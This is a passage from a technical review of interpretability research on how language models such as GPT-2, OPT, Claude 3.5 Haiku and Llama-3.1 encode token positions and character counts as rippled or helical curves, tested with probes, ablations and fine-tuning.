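Song and Zhong also trained a small transformer to add numbers of up to 10 digits, written out as text. It had 256 dimensions and 33 positions, and it reached over 99% accuracy on sums like those in its training data. The similarities between its average activations at different positions were jagged. The ten slowest waves accounted for only about 50% of the squared coefficients, compared with 99.7% for GPT-2. If all 33 positions had perpendicular directions, the figure would be about 30%. A version with rotary embeddings was jagged too.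 Training a transformer therefore doesn't always produce smooth slow waves, and the type of text matters. One step along the sequence can change a digit's place value, so neighbouring positions may need quite different treatment.

### Comparing model sizes

If wider models give positions more dimensions, they should ring more according to the simulation but eventually stop ringing according to the truncation argument. Luo and Love compared several families of models by averaging the cosine between position vectors at each distance. GPT-2, OPT and Galactica differ in their training text, with Meta's OPT trained on general text and Galactica on academic papers. CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code.

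| Model | Positions | Width | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 1,024 | 768 to 1,600 | Smooth oscillation at every size |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | 2,048 | 768 and 2,048 | Oscillates |
| Galactica 6.7B | 2,048 | 4,096 | Closer to a steady fall |
| OPT-125M | 2,048 | 768 | No regular oscillation |
| OPT-350M | 2,048 | 1,024 | Oscillates much like GPT-2 |
| OPT-1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | 2,048 | 2,048 to 4,096 | No regular oscillation |
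| CodeParrot 110M | 1,024 | 768 | Oscillates, but differently from GPT-2 small |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | 1,024 | 1,600 | Differs from both CodeParrot 110M and GPT-2 XL |

Galactica fits the truncation argument because its ripples fade in the widest model. OPT fits it only above 350 million parameters. Below that, the ripples appear as the width grows from 768 to 1,024, the same direction of change as in the simulation. GPT-2 keeps its oscillation as its width doubles, but the helix in the first three components is much less clear in the largest model, GPT-2 XL. The positions in that model could be using more dimensions, but confirming this would require the variance of each component at each size.

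OPT-125M and Galactica 125M are the clearest evidence against a rule based on width. Both have 768 dimensions and 2,048 positions, but only Galactica oscillates. CodeParrot 110M and GPT-2 small also have the same width and range but different ripples. Luo and Love point out that the peaks and troughs do not line up across sizes or architectures, and conclude that the ripples probably don't reflect a hierarchy in the text, such as sentences and paragraphs. A fixed-length unit of text should give the same period in models of different sizes. The same argument applies to any explanation that ties the period to one feature of language.

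Luo and Love also examined models of GPT-2 small's size that they had trained on neuroscience articles, with the text in forward, backward or scrambled order. The similarity between position embeddings in these models fell weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and then returned to zero. The model trained on scrambled text could not have learned normal word order, so the dip doesn't require learning it. None of the models reproduced GPT-2's strong oscillation, despite having the same architecture.

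The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, because larger models also have more layers and the developers did not hold all the training settings fixed. Width is a poor measure of how many dimensions are available to encode positions. The similarities are also cosines between raw vectors, so an offset shared by all positions could hide a dip.

Luo and Love ask whether the oscillations help or are artifacts of training. They suggest that the ripples may help to distinguish positions, especially at long distances. But only the dip could do this, since the rise after it increases the risk of a wrong turn. Their suggestion also differs from the resolution argument, in which ripples help at short distances.

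### What is different about OPT-350M

OPT-350M is the only OPT model with a clear GPT-2-like ripple, and its architecture differs from that of the other OPT models in two ways. The first is when it rescales activations. Hugging Face lists rescaling before attention as the default for OPT models, but OPT-350M's configuration file, *opt-350m / config.json*, turns this off. The model instead rescales after each attention or feed-forward step.

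The other difference is that the token embeddings have 512 dimensions, while the rest of the model has 1,024. The code of vLLM, a program for running language models, includes a linear layer that maps token embeddings to the full width only when the two sizes differ. The model then adds the position vectors, which have 1,024 dimensions.

The mapped token embeddings can span at most 512 directions, which leaves at least 512 free for positions. If a shortage of dimensions caused the ripple, OPT-350M should have a weaker ripple than a model of the same width with full-size token embeddings. In the simulation, the extra free directions would instead produce more ringing. So this feature fits the simulation better than the truncation argument, but only if the number of free directions limits the position code.

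The order of the rescaling could matter because of vector length. The first attention step in OPT-350M uses the sum of token and position vectors without rescaling it, so longer position vectors directly produce larger attention scores. Gibson's reason for keeping lengths constant doesn't apply to that step, because making vectors longer there doesn't reduce their angular spacing. This should weaken the pressure to bend the curve, so the normalization argument doesn't predict a ripple in this model either.

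GPT-2 has neither feature, since it rescales before attention and uses full-width token embeddings, but its position embeddings oscillate at every size, so neither feature is necessary for a ripple. OPT-350M differs from OPT-125M in these settings as well as in width, so comparing the two is not a clean test of width. Training copies of both models with one of these settings changed at a time would show whether either setting explains the difference.

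## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

GPT-2 reads a token's position from a learned table, but no model has such a table for the number of characters since the last line break. A model receives one number per token and no letters, so it has to learn how long each token is and add up the lengths. The count matters in text with a fixed line width, such as source code or archived emails, where a line should break if the next word would not fit. Gurnee and colleagues proposed their trade-off to explain the curve that represents this count, and other researchers have since measured the curve in open models.

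### Measurements in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and put new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed line width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

A linear probe recovered the count from the residual stream after layer 1, the model's second layer, with an R² of 0.985. If each width contributes the same amount of text, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33, so this R² corresponds to an error of about 4 characters. A classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts had an error of 5. In the earlier calculation for a three-dimensional helix, errors of this size corresponded to a noise level of about 0.2, at which two turns were best. The comparison holds only if the error comes from noise in the activation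 and not from the model's estimate of the count.

The 150 mean activations after layer 2 form a twisting curve, and six principal components explain 95% of their variance. In the first three components the curve looks like a helix, and in the next three it has a more complicated twist. For six dimensions, the similarity argument predicts waves with one, two and three cycles over the range.

The Fourier fit gives some support for this. Waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, so six waves should explain about 85% or more. If those were the six slowest waves, little variance would remain for faster ones. A code with equal circles of 1, 3 and 7 turns, which did better in the resolution calculation at low noise, has a third of its variance in the fastest circle. But averaging over an error of 5 characters would reduce that third to about 7%,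 so the mean curve can't rule out such a code.

The gap between the two fits is also smaller for Haiku than for a random walk. One sine and cosine pair that makes whole cycles over the range captures 61% of a random walk's variance, while two principal components capture 76%. Haiku's curve is therefore closer to a sum of whole cycles than a random walk is.

The ringing in Haiku's cosine similarities also fits a sum of slow waves that each complete a whole number of cycles. With three equal pairs of waves, the centred similarity would cross zero at a distance of 19 characters, fall to −0.44 at about 31 and rise to only 0.02 at about 54. We would therefore expect faint bands under the truncation argument, and checking the distances at which they appear would be a stricter test than checking that they exist.

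The ringing also grows from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of layers 0 to 3 and compared the cosines around counts 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer, the central peak narrowed and the secondary rings grew higher. This matches the prediction that a code with a shorter reach rings more. But a more accurate count could have a similar effect even if the code kept its shape. If the error in the count fell from 10 characters to 5, a wave with three cycles would keep 82% of its height in the averages instead of 45%.

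### How attention heads build the curve

Haiku's count becomes more accurate over the first layers. Five attention heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

For the first few tokens of a line, each of these layer-0 heads attends only to the last line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, then to the previous four to eight tokens. Its output amounts to an estimate of the character count based on the number of tokens and their average length of about four characters, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Once the line break is too far back for the head to attend to it, the output no longer indicates how far along the line the current token is.

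Each layer-0 head's average output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads change their outputs at different points along the line of text, so their sum is a curve. Five one-dimensional outputs can span at most five dimensions, so the number of heads limits the dimensionality of the layer-0 curve, whatever the best trade-off would be. The layer-1 heads write curved outputs because they also read the estimate from layer 0.

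This construction resembles a random walk. As the count grows, one head after another moves the sum in its own direction. If those directions were perpendicular and the heads acted in turn, PCA would find slow waves in the sum, even though each head contributes only a single bend. The heads could still have learned directions and offsets that give a good trade-off, but the slow waves are not evidence that they did.

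### Ranges that widen with the count

Gurnee and colleagues also described the curve with sparse features. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten responded smoothly to the character count, and about two of them were active for most counts. A reconstruction from these ten followed the mean curve closely, apart from mild kinks near the feature vectors.

In one prompt, one feature was active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from roughly 45 to 65. Ten features at that spacing would cover only about 100 characters, but later features respond to wider stretches and cover the rest of the range. Dictionaries of different sizes gave nearly the same ranges, including the widening, so the widening is unlikely to come from the choice of dictionary.

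The circular similarity argument doesn't predict this widening, and the resolution argument predicts it only if high counts are rarer. In the wrapped dataset, a count of 10 is about 24 times as common as a count of 140, because few widths allow lines that long. If the training text had the same mix of widths, the cube-root rule would space the vectors for counts near 10 about 2.9 times as far apart as those for counts near 140.

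Accumulating errors would also widen the ranges. If every token added an independent error to the estimated count, the total error would grow with the square root of the count, so it would be 3.7 times larger at 140 characters than at 10. Features that respond to the estimate would then respond to a wider range of true counts. This widening would be gradual, whereas the cube-root rule would widen the ranges abruptly beyond a common line width, such as 80 characters.

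Gurnee and colleagues offer a third possibility, that the start of the line is a natural anchor for the features. They also found that some features depend on more than the count. Three features responded at about 20 to 45 characters, but one did so at every line width, another responded more strongly on wide lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of the line. The mean activation for a count can therefore also reflect the line's width.

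### Other counts in the same model

The measurements only partly support the prediction that Haiku's shorter counts need fewer dimensions than the character count. This prediction assumes that the number of dimensions depends only on how many values a code has to separate.

| Count in Haiku | Range | Variance of the leading components |
|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last line break | 1 to 150 | 95% in six |
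| Characters remaining in the line | below 40 | 92% in two |
| Characters in a single token | 1 to 14 | 70% in three |

The code for the number of characters remaining in the line fits the prediction. Three attention heads compare the character count with the line width. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional and varies most over a different part of the range, and the three outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions. The top two principal components of a random walk would hold 76% of the variance, so this code is more compact than smoothness alone would make it.

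Token length is an exception, so a limit on dimensions set by the range of values can't be the only influence on the shape of these curves. It has the fewest values, but the first three principal components hold only 70% of the variance of its vectors, compared with 84% for a random walk with 14 positions and 23% for 14 perpendicular directions. The curve is roughly circular in the first two components and oscillates along the third. Each vector is an average of the model's embeddings for tokens of one length, and those embeddings also store the meaning of each word. The averages for rare lengths include few tokens, so leftover differences between words may account for some of the extra dimensions.

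About 90% of the way through the model, Gurnee and colleagues examined its representations of the characters remaining and the length of the next token, both over the range 1 to 15. The two curves lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bent only moderately. A plane in three dimensions could then separate the cases in which the line should break from the others, with an AUC of 0.91 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). The moderate curvature agrees with the prediction that a greater need for linear readout should flatten the curve, although the small range may explain it equally well.

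The probe vectors for row and column numbers also showed ringing in large synthetic Markdown tables, where vertical bars separate the cells. In three principal components, the vectors traced a curve like the seam of a baseball. As with the months, this shape doesn't by itself show a shortage of dimensions. At line breaks, Haiku also stores the width of the previous line, using a family of features that covers the range of widths as the count features do for counts.

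Ringing appears in a larger open model on a related counting task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts that repeat random strings of equal length, from 5 to 49 characters. They measured the vectors that three attention heads use to compare the current position with the length of the earlier strings. After centring, the cosine between the vectors for a position and a length was highest when the two were about equal, fell as the difference between them grew, and then rose slightly. The heads' learned matrices have already transformed these vectors, so the curve they form may differ in shape from the one in the residual stream.

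Ringing over only 45 values suggests that the ripples in this code are finer than one turn every 150 characters or so. A curve with that period would cover less than a third of a turn, and its centred cosines would fall without rising again. Dunefsky and colleagues also found that the vectors for lengths in words, random characters and DNA sequences line up across tasks after a constant rescaling, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. One unit of length in one task therefore corresponds to several in another, and the code has no fixed period in characters across all of them.

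### Open models at one line width

In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky repeated part of the Haiku study on seven open models from five families. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. For each model, they fitted linear probes at every layer, chose the layer with the highest R² and applied PCA to the mean activations there. The error column below converts R² into characters, assuming the counts are spread evenly over the range. Newline accuracy is the share of wrap points at which the model's most likely next token contains a line break.

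| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Probe error, in characters | Variance in three components | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% | not listed |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% | 64% to 75% across the family |
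| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% | 12% to 20% across the family |

GPT-2 does badly at every size, although it has a clear helix for token positions. GPT-2 XL reaches 19.7%, while the much smaller Pythia-410m reaches 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that exposure to formatted text during training matters more than size.

The probe's R² does not reliably indicate how well a model predicts line breaks. Gemma-3-4B has a lower R² than Pythia-160m, but even the weakest Gemma-3 model predicts line breaks far better than Pythia-160m does. A model may store the count in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly, or use other cues, such as the number of characters remaining. The shape of the curve may also cause some of the probe error, because a linear probe can reach an R² of at most 0.87 on an arc covering 0.8 of a turn, even without noise.

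Three components hold 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2. In Gemma-2-9B, a fourth raises the share from 93.9% to 97.6%. In GPT-2, six components hold only 81.7%, but its count signal is so weak that leftover differences between the averages may account for much of the variance. The larger number of components is therefore not evidence of a richer code.

Sinii and Balagansky also looked for individual features in Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2. Many of the features that varied most with the character count responded to a limited range of counts, like Haiku's, with peaks near 62 characters in Llama and 69 in Gemma-2. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole range of counts.

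### What a period of 155 means

In the plane of the first two components, each mean activation has an angle around the centre, and this angle changes with the count. T-Tech's web version of the study fits a straight line to it,

θ(v) = ωv + b, with T = 2π/|ω|,

where T is the period, the number of characters per full turn. The fit gives 154.7 for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen and 155.1 for Gemma-2, with an R² of 0.93 to 0.98. GPT-2 has a period of 177 and an R² of 0.89.

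A period of 155 characters gives 150/155, or 0.97, of a turn over a range of 150. A single loop is not a ripple, so any ripple in these models must lie in the third component or beyond. The truncation argument predicts a wave with one cycle, but it also predicts one with two cycles when four centred dimensions are available. The resolution argument allows a single turn if the noise is high. A straight ray would reach Llama's probe error of 20 characters at a noise level of about 0.46, more than twice the level at which two turns were best.

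The fit overstates how far the curve turns. T-Tech also gives the average change in angle per character, and multiplying this by the 149 steps gives 289 degrees between the two ends for Llama, or 0.80 of a turn. The curve turns faster in the middle of the range than near the ends, and the fitted line mostly follows the middle.

Smooth codes with no preferred period behave the same way. The first four rows of the table come from T-Tech's measurements, and the rest come from applying the same fit to the smooth codes described earlier. The last row is for the code averaged over an error of 20 characters in the model's count, which is the error of Llama's probe.

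| Curve over 150 counts | Fitted period | Turn between the ends | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 155 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 154 | 0.79 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 155 | 0.73 | 94% |
| GPT-2 | 177 | 0.75 | 79% |
| Random walk | 184 | 0.65 | 83% |
| Exponential fall-off, reach 5% of the range | 156 | 0.79 | 28% |
| The same, averaged over an error of 20 characters | 163 | 0.75 | 98% |

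The exponential code has no period of its own, but fitting gives one close to the length of the range. With the averaging, the code comes near the open models on all three measures. The match depends on the size of the error. With an error of 10 characters, three components would hold only 77% of the variance, and the code would need a longer reach to compensate. The period and the number of components in the open models therefore don't show that anything other than smoothness and an uncertain count shaped the curve.

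A single line width also leaves the cause of the period open, because two possible explanations both give a period of 155 at a width of 150. The first is a fixed resolution, in which the model turns the curve by about 2.3 degrees per character because that keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart. Lines of 75 characters would then trace half a turn and lines of 300 characters two turns. The second is a scaled first harmonic, in which the curve makes about one turn over whatever range it has to cover. The period would then be about 75 for the shorter lines and 300 for the longer ones.

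Rewrapping the text at other widths would not settle this if the researchers reran PCA for each width. A half circle, centred on its own average, appears to make 0.68 of a turn around that centre, so PCA on shorter lines would find a period close to the new range even if the code had not changed. Fitting the plane on the 150-character lines and projecting the other lines onto it would avoid this problem. Todd and colleagues ran a similar test in Llama. They fitted directions on shorter lines, extended the counts to 300 and found no second turn, which is evidence against a fixed period in those directions.

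Haiku's data bear on a different version of scaling, in which the curve would stretch to fit the line width of the current text. A count of 40 would then lie at the end of the loop in text 40 characters wide, and about a quarter of the way round in text 150 characters wide. Averaging over 28 widths would remove most of the curve. Haiku's averages still show ringing, which suggests that its code follows the absolute count, although some features also depend on the width.

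The direction in which a curve rotates is arbitrary, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing one component reverses the rotation. T-Tech nevertheless treats the opposite directions in Llama and Gemma-2 as a difference between the models. The consistency of the direction is more useful. Llama's curve turns the same way at 99% of the steps and Gemma-2's at 80%, but GPT-2's at only 58%, little better than chance.

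### The size of the monotone component

Haiku's probe score doesn't show how large its monotone component is, since a probe can read a direction that holds very little variance. For the open models, the resolution argument predicts a small monotone component. It predicts half the variance on the axis only when the helix has neighbouring turns to keep apart, and a single turn has none. For one turn, the squared speed in the helix formula is 3q + π²(1 − q), where q is the share of variance on the axis, and it is greatest at q = 0. The axis is then needed only to keep the two ends apart, and an arc of 0.8 of a turn already leaves them 1.2 radii from each other.

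In Llama, Todd and colleagues found that two principal components rotate while the third rises almost steadily. The third component can hold at most a third of the variance, less than the half expected for the rising axis of a helix with several turns. This fits the single-turn prediction. However, the third component may understate the monotone share, because a direction that mixes it with the first two might rise at every step and hold more variance.

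The smooth codes allow shares from about 10% to 61%, depending on their reach. After averaging over the count error, the slowest wave in the exponential code with a reach of 5% would hold about 60%, but that wave falls again near the ends, so it doesn't rise at every step. Calculating the largest share along a direction that does, in each model and at several widths, would test the predictions in a way that the fitted period can't.

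### Six dimensions or three

At a threshold of 95%, Haiku's curve needs six dimensions and most of the open models' curves need three. The studies differ in models, layers, line widths and the accuracy of the count, and each of these differences could contribute to the gap.

The accuracy of the count may matter most. Averaging over an error of 5 characters keeps 67% of the variance of a wave with three cycles, while an error of 20 characters keeps about 0.2%. So two models could use the same curve, and the one with the less accurate count would show fewer dimensions in its averages. The seven open models roughly follow this pattern. Leaving out GPT-2, the share of variance in three components tends to rise as the probe gets worse, from 93.9% for Gemma-2-9B (the best probe) to 98.2% for Gemma-3-4B (the worst). Pythia-160m is the main exception.

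The trade-off theories also predict that a model that needs finer distinctions, or has less noise, should use more turns and more dimensions. Haiku's six dimensions could therefore reflect either a code adapted to its more accurate count or the same kind of smooth curve with less blurring. Measuring single activations instead of averages would help to separate these explanations, because the fast waves would still be there in the second case.

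In the Haiku dataset, short lines contribute only low counts, so the lines that contribute to each mean are wider, on average, at higher counts. Their average width is about 56 characters at a count of 10 and 145 at a count of 140, again assuming equal text at each width. If the model stores the line width at every token, this adds a component to the curve that rises with the count but represents line width.

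Wrapping every line at 150 characters removes that problem but creates another. The number of characters remaining is then always 150 minus the count, give or take the length of the last word, so if a model represents both, they appear in the same curve and the averages can't separate them. The best layers in the open models lie between 3 and 18, which in some of them is late enough that the activations may already represent the characters remaining. Representing both would tend to add dimensions, so it can't explain why the open models have fewer.

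The layers could also matter because the three dimensions found at one layer may be fewer than a model uses at others. Gurnee and colleagues measured Haiku's curve after layer 2, where the probes showed the ringing still growing. The count did not peak in the first two layers of any of the open models. Sinii and Balagansky analysed each model only at the layer with the best linear probe, which favours layers where the curve is easy to read out linearly. In Gemma-3-4B this was layer 18, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found extra grooves in that model's curve by layer 26.

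## Experiments that remove, move or retrain the curve

A model could store a count as a rippled curve but use only the slowly varying part of it, and measuring averages would not reveal this. Researchers test which parts matter with interventions, in which they change the activations during a run and check how the predictions change.

### Removing and replacing the count in Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions on the six-dimensional curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, an ablation, they set the leading principal components of the count's mean activations to zero at one early layer, then did the same with an equal number of random directions. Removing the count's components raised the loss strongly only when the next token was a line break.

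Features often share directions in the residual stream, so an ablation can also delete unrelated information. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a problem here because the count is active at almost every token, which leaves less room for other features in the same directions. The damage was limited to line breaks, which supports their view.

The second intervention replaced the count. The prompt has lines of up to 50 characters, and its last line stops at character 42, just before the word "aluminum". The word and its full stop need ten more characters, so the model should break the line. The researchers changed each activation a to

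a − μ(42) + μ(c),

where μ(c) is the mean activation for count c, and tried many values of c. They made the change at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower to keep the two consistent. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six leading dimensions was enough. The same two experiments worked on the two-dimensional code for the number of characters remaining.

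Changing the text can also disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@", a string that marks positions in git diffs (records of changes to code), into the prompt. Attention heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one then also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mostly code delimiters, lowered it a lot. The drop correlated with how much attention the string drew away from its usual target.

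These results show that Haiku uses the count and that the six dimensions contain enough of it to control line breaks. A straight code would have given the same results, because deleting it would also remove the count and adding μ(c) − μ(42) would also shift the count. Finding a role for the bends requires looking at how later layers read the curve.

### How boundary heads compare the count with the line width

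An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The score for a current activation x and an earlier activation y is

xᵀ B y,

where the matrix B is the product of the head's two learned matrices (query and key). To predict a line break, the model has to compare the character count at the current token with the line width, which it stores at the previous line break.

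In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose matrix B lines up each count i with a slightly larger width, i + ε. They saw this alignment by passing their probe vectors for counts and widths through the head's matrices and comparing the two resulting curves. Because of the offset, the score for the previous line break is highest when the current line is nearly full. The same head works for any line width because the alignment holds along the whole curve. Ringing also gives the scores a weak second peak, but it has little effect because softmax exaggerates the differences between scores.

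One boundary head is not enough to distinguish every number of characters remaining, because its response peaks at a certain distance from the end of the line and falls off on both sides. Its output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The three heads that build Haiku's code for the characters remaining therefore have different offsets. One head's output changes most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 characters remaining, another's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15, so the sums of their outputs for successive counts are almost evenly spaced.

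Because several heads read the same two curves at different offsets, the curves must have a shape that linear maps can slide along itself, at least approximately. A single head would not require this, since the model could store the line width on a curve already shifted by the right amount.

### Why a ray fails and a wave works

If the model stored both numbers on rays, with i steps along one direction for the count and k steps along another for the width, the score would be proportional to i × k. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this product keeps rising and has no natural threshold. For example, a head that responds at character 45 in lines of 50 would have a threshold of 2,250, so in lines of 100 it would respond at character 22 or 23, far too early.

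This argument applies to a ray that starts at the origin. Activations also have components that stay the same across counts, such as one shared by all line-break tokens. If the count is stored as (1, i) and the width as (1, k), we can choose the matrix B so that the score is i − k. At every width, that score rises as the line fills, and softmax can turn it into a threshold. The score can't peak at a chosen distance, because it is linear in k, but several heads with different thresholds could divide up the last 20 characters. So a straight code with a constant component could do the comparison, although it would need long vectors to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable.

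A wave allows the shift without long vectors. For a sine and cosine pair with angular frequency ω, moving from v to v + ε is a rotation by the angle ωε:

cos ω(v + ε) = cos ωε · cos ωv − sin ωε · sin ωv,
sin ω(v + ε) = sin ωε · cos ωv + cos ωε · sin ωv.

The coefficients depend on ε but not on v, so one matrix moves every value. With several pairs, the matrix rotates each pair by its own angle. To shift a code with one, two and three cycles over 150 characters by five characters, it rotates the pairs by 12, 24 and 36 degrees. If the width uses the same code, the score for count i and width k is

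s(i, k) = Σ aⱼ² cos ωⱼ(k − i − ε),

where aⱼ is the height of wave j. The score depends only on k − i and peaks at k = i + ε, which is how the boundary heads behave.

Gurnee and colleagues prove the same result without using the formulas for waves. In the full 150-dimensional code on a circle, a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place turns each value's vector into the next value's. This shift doesn't change the table of similarities, so it preserves the groups of eigenvectors that truncation keeps or drops, and it still works after the code is reduced to a few dimensions.

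A generic curve with high curvature doesn't allow this. For example, the baseball seam from the attraction-and-repulsion simulation has too few coordinates to rotate its three waves. With 150 values on the version described earlier, the best linear map for a five-value shift removes only about 12% of the squared distance between each point and its target, so the head's output would be hardly closer to the right place than with no shift at all.

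In a long code with few dimensions, such as 150 vectors in six dimensions, if all the vectors have the same length and one linear map moves each to the next, every coordinate must be a sum of waves of constant height, possibly plus a constant. Any other component would grow or shrink as the map was applied repeatedly, changing the vectors' lengths. A linear map can also move each vector on a parabola to the next, but those vectors get longer.

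This gives a third explanation for the curve's shape, in which the curve bends because later layers need to compute with the count. It explains why Haiku's curve is close to a sum of waves and the simulated curves are not. But a single circle also allows the shift, and it has no ripple. The faster waves only sharpen the comparison. Five characters from its peak, the score has fallen by 2% for a circle with one turn and by 10% for a code with three equal waves. A head can compensate for a blunt peak with larger weights, but these also amplify noise in the activations. So the reason for the ripples is the same as in the resolution argument.

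Circles of any frequency allow the shift, so the need for it favours neither trade-off argument. Haiku's curve turns more slowly at high counts, so a fixed rotation covers more characters there. If the width code slows down in the same way, boundary heads should respond further from the end of the line when lines are long. A curve with evenly spaced counts wouldn't produce this effect.

### A countdown circuit shared across tasks

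Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by asking it to write sentences with a given number of words and a given final word. They used patching, which copies activations from one run into another. When they copied in the activation storing the target length from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, the final word became much more likely at the shorter length. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, the last layer where later tokens read the length.

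In layer 18, only three attention heads copied noticeably from the token that stored the length. One contributed most early in the sentence, another from the middle, and the third at the end, so their total output rose smoothly as the sentence approached its target length.

The same heads work when the prompt doesn't include a length. Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts with two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third string. They replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from prompts whose strings had between 10 and 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as when the whole prompt contained shorter strings. The activations at the delimiters therefore store the target length in a form that the model uses.

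The three countdown heads provide separate evidence for the shift. In this model, groups of eight heads share a key matrix. All three heads are in one group, so they compare the current position with the same curve of lengths. Two of them match each position with about the same length, and the third with a somewhat longer one. This difference can only come from their query matrices, which place the position curve at different offsets along the length curve.

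To see where else the model uses these heads, the researchers built probes from their outputs and ran them over 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cells in aligned tables and SHA-256 hashes, which are always 64 characters long. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show the variety of uses but not how common each one is. A code used for so many lengths benefits from a comparison that works at any length, which waves provide. But Dunefsky and colleagues patched whole activations, so their experiments don't test whether the comparison needs ripples.

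### Removing the curve from Llama-3.1-8B

Todd and colleagues studied a smaller model in more detail. They measured line-breaking error, the average number of characters by which the model's first predicted line break misses the line width, allowing for the length of the next word. On 300 web documents wrapped at widths up to 300 characters, the error was 13.5 characters, mostly because the model sometimes broke lines 40 to 100 characters too early. The error was 32.9 characters when the model had only one to three earlier lines to learn from.

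Setting the top three principal components of the mean curve to zero at layer 5, where the count is easiest to read, raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150. The increase was larger for wider lines, and removing three random directions had no effect. Zeroing can do harm by pushing activations outside their usual range, so the researchers also replaced the components with their average values, which gave very similar results.

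They then tried a different set of three directions, the "helix frame", made up of a linear probe for the count and two probes trained to match a cosine and a sine with a period of 155 characters. The activations fit an ideal helix well in this frame (R² of 0.69), but removing the frame had little effect at widths up to 150 and raised the error for longer lines.

The two sets of directions differ because a probe can read a value from directions that hold little of the variance. The count can also remain in other directions after a probe's direction is removed. A clean helix can therefore appear in directions that the model barely needs for the task, so a good helix fit isn't evidence that the model uses the helix.

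### Training the curve without training the output

Todd and colleagues also changed the curve by training. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained small additions to the weights of layers 0 to 5 (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning on next-token prediction reduced the error to 4.6 characters. In what they call geometric supervision, the loss depended only on the layer-5 activations, measured in the helix frame. One part moved the mean activation for each count towards its point on an ideal helix, and the other reduced the scatter around each mean towards half its original size.

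Both versions trained on widths of 20 to 150 characters. Geometric supervision reduced the error from 13.5 to 7.3, although the model never received feedback on its line breaks. With five or more earlier lines in the prompt, the two methods' errors differed by at most about 0.4 characters. Geometric supervision raised the curve's fit to the ideal helix from 0.69 to 0.93. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the lower error, even though it raised the fit only to 0.73.

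For counts up to 300, the fit was only 0.18 for the original model and 0.34 after geometric supervision, because neither curve made a second turn. Geometric supervision also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning left both scores almost unchanged.

To test whether the improved helix caused the gain, the researchers copied the trained model's three helix coordinates at layer 5 into the original model. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, whichever trained model the coordinates came from. They also patched the directions in which the two models' activations differed most. With 64 directions the error was still 13.6, and it took 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions to reduce it to 9.3. At layers 14 to 20, 64 directions were enough to reach about 9.3.

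Most of the benefit therefore reaches the output through activations outside the helix frame. Training the early layers to produce a cleaner helix may make them count more accurately, and that count may then spread through many other directions. This would explain why supervising the helix helps so much more than copying it. So the success of the training doesn't show that the helix itself causes the improvement.

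### A line against a helix

The appendix by Todd and colleagues compares several other training targets, using the same small additions to the weights, the same data and the same layer for each. It reports the mean and standard deviation of the error over three training runs.

| Training target | Directions used | Error, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 13.5 |
| Correct next token (ordinary fine-tuning) | none | 4.6 ± 0.1 |
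| Ideal helix | Helix frame | 7.3 ± 0.1 |
| The count itself, by regression on every token | Count probe | 7.9 ± 0.1 |
| Ideal circle, without the rising coordinate | Two wave probes | 8.2 ± 0.3 |
| Evenly spaced line | Count probe | 8.4 ± 0.2 |
| The model's own mean curve, enlarged | Helix frame | 9.0 ± 0.4 |
| The model's own mean curve, enlarged | Top three principal components | 9.6 ± 0.8 |
| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 ± 0.7 |
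| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 ± 0.8 |

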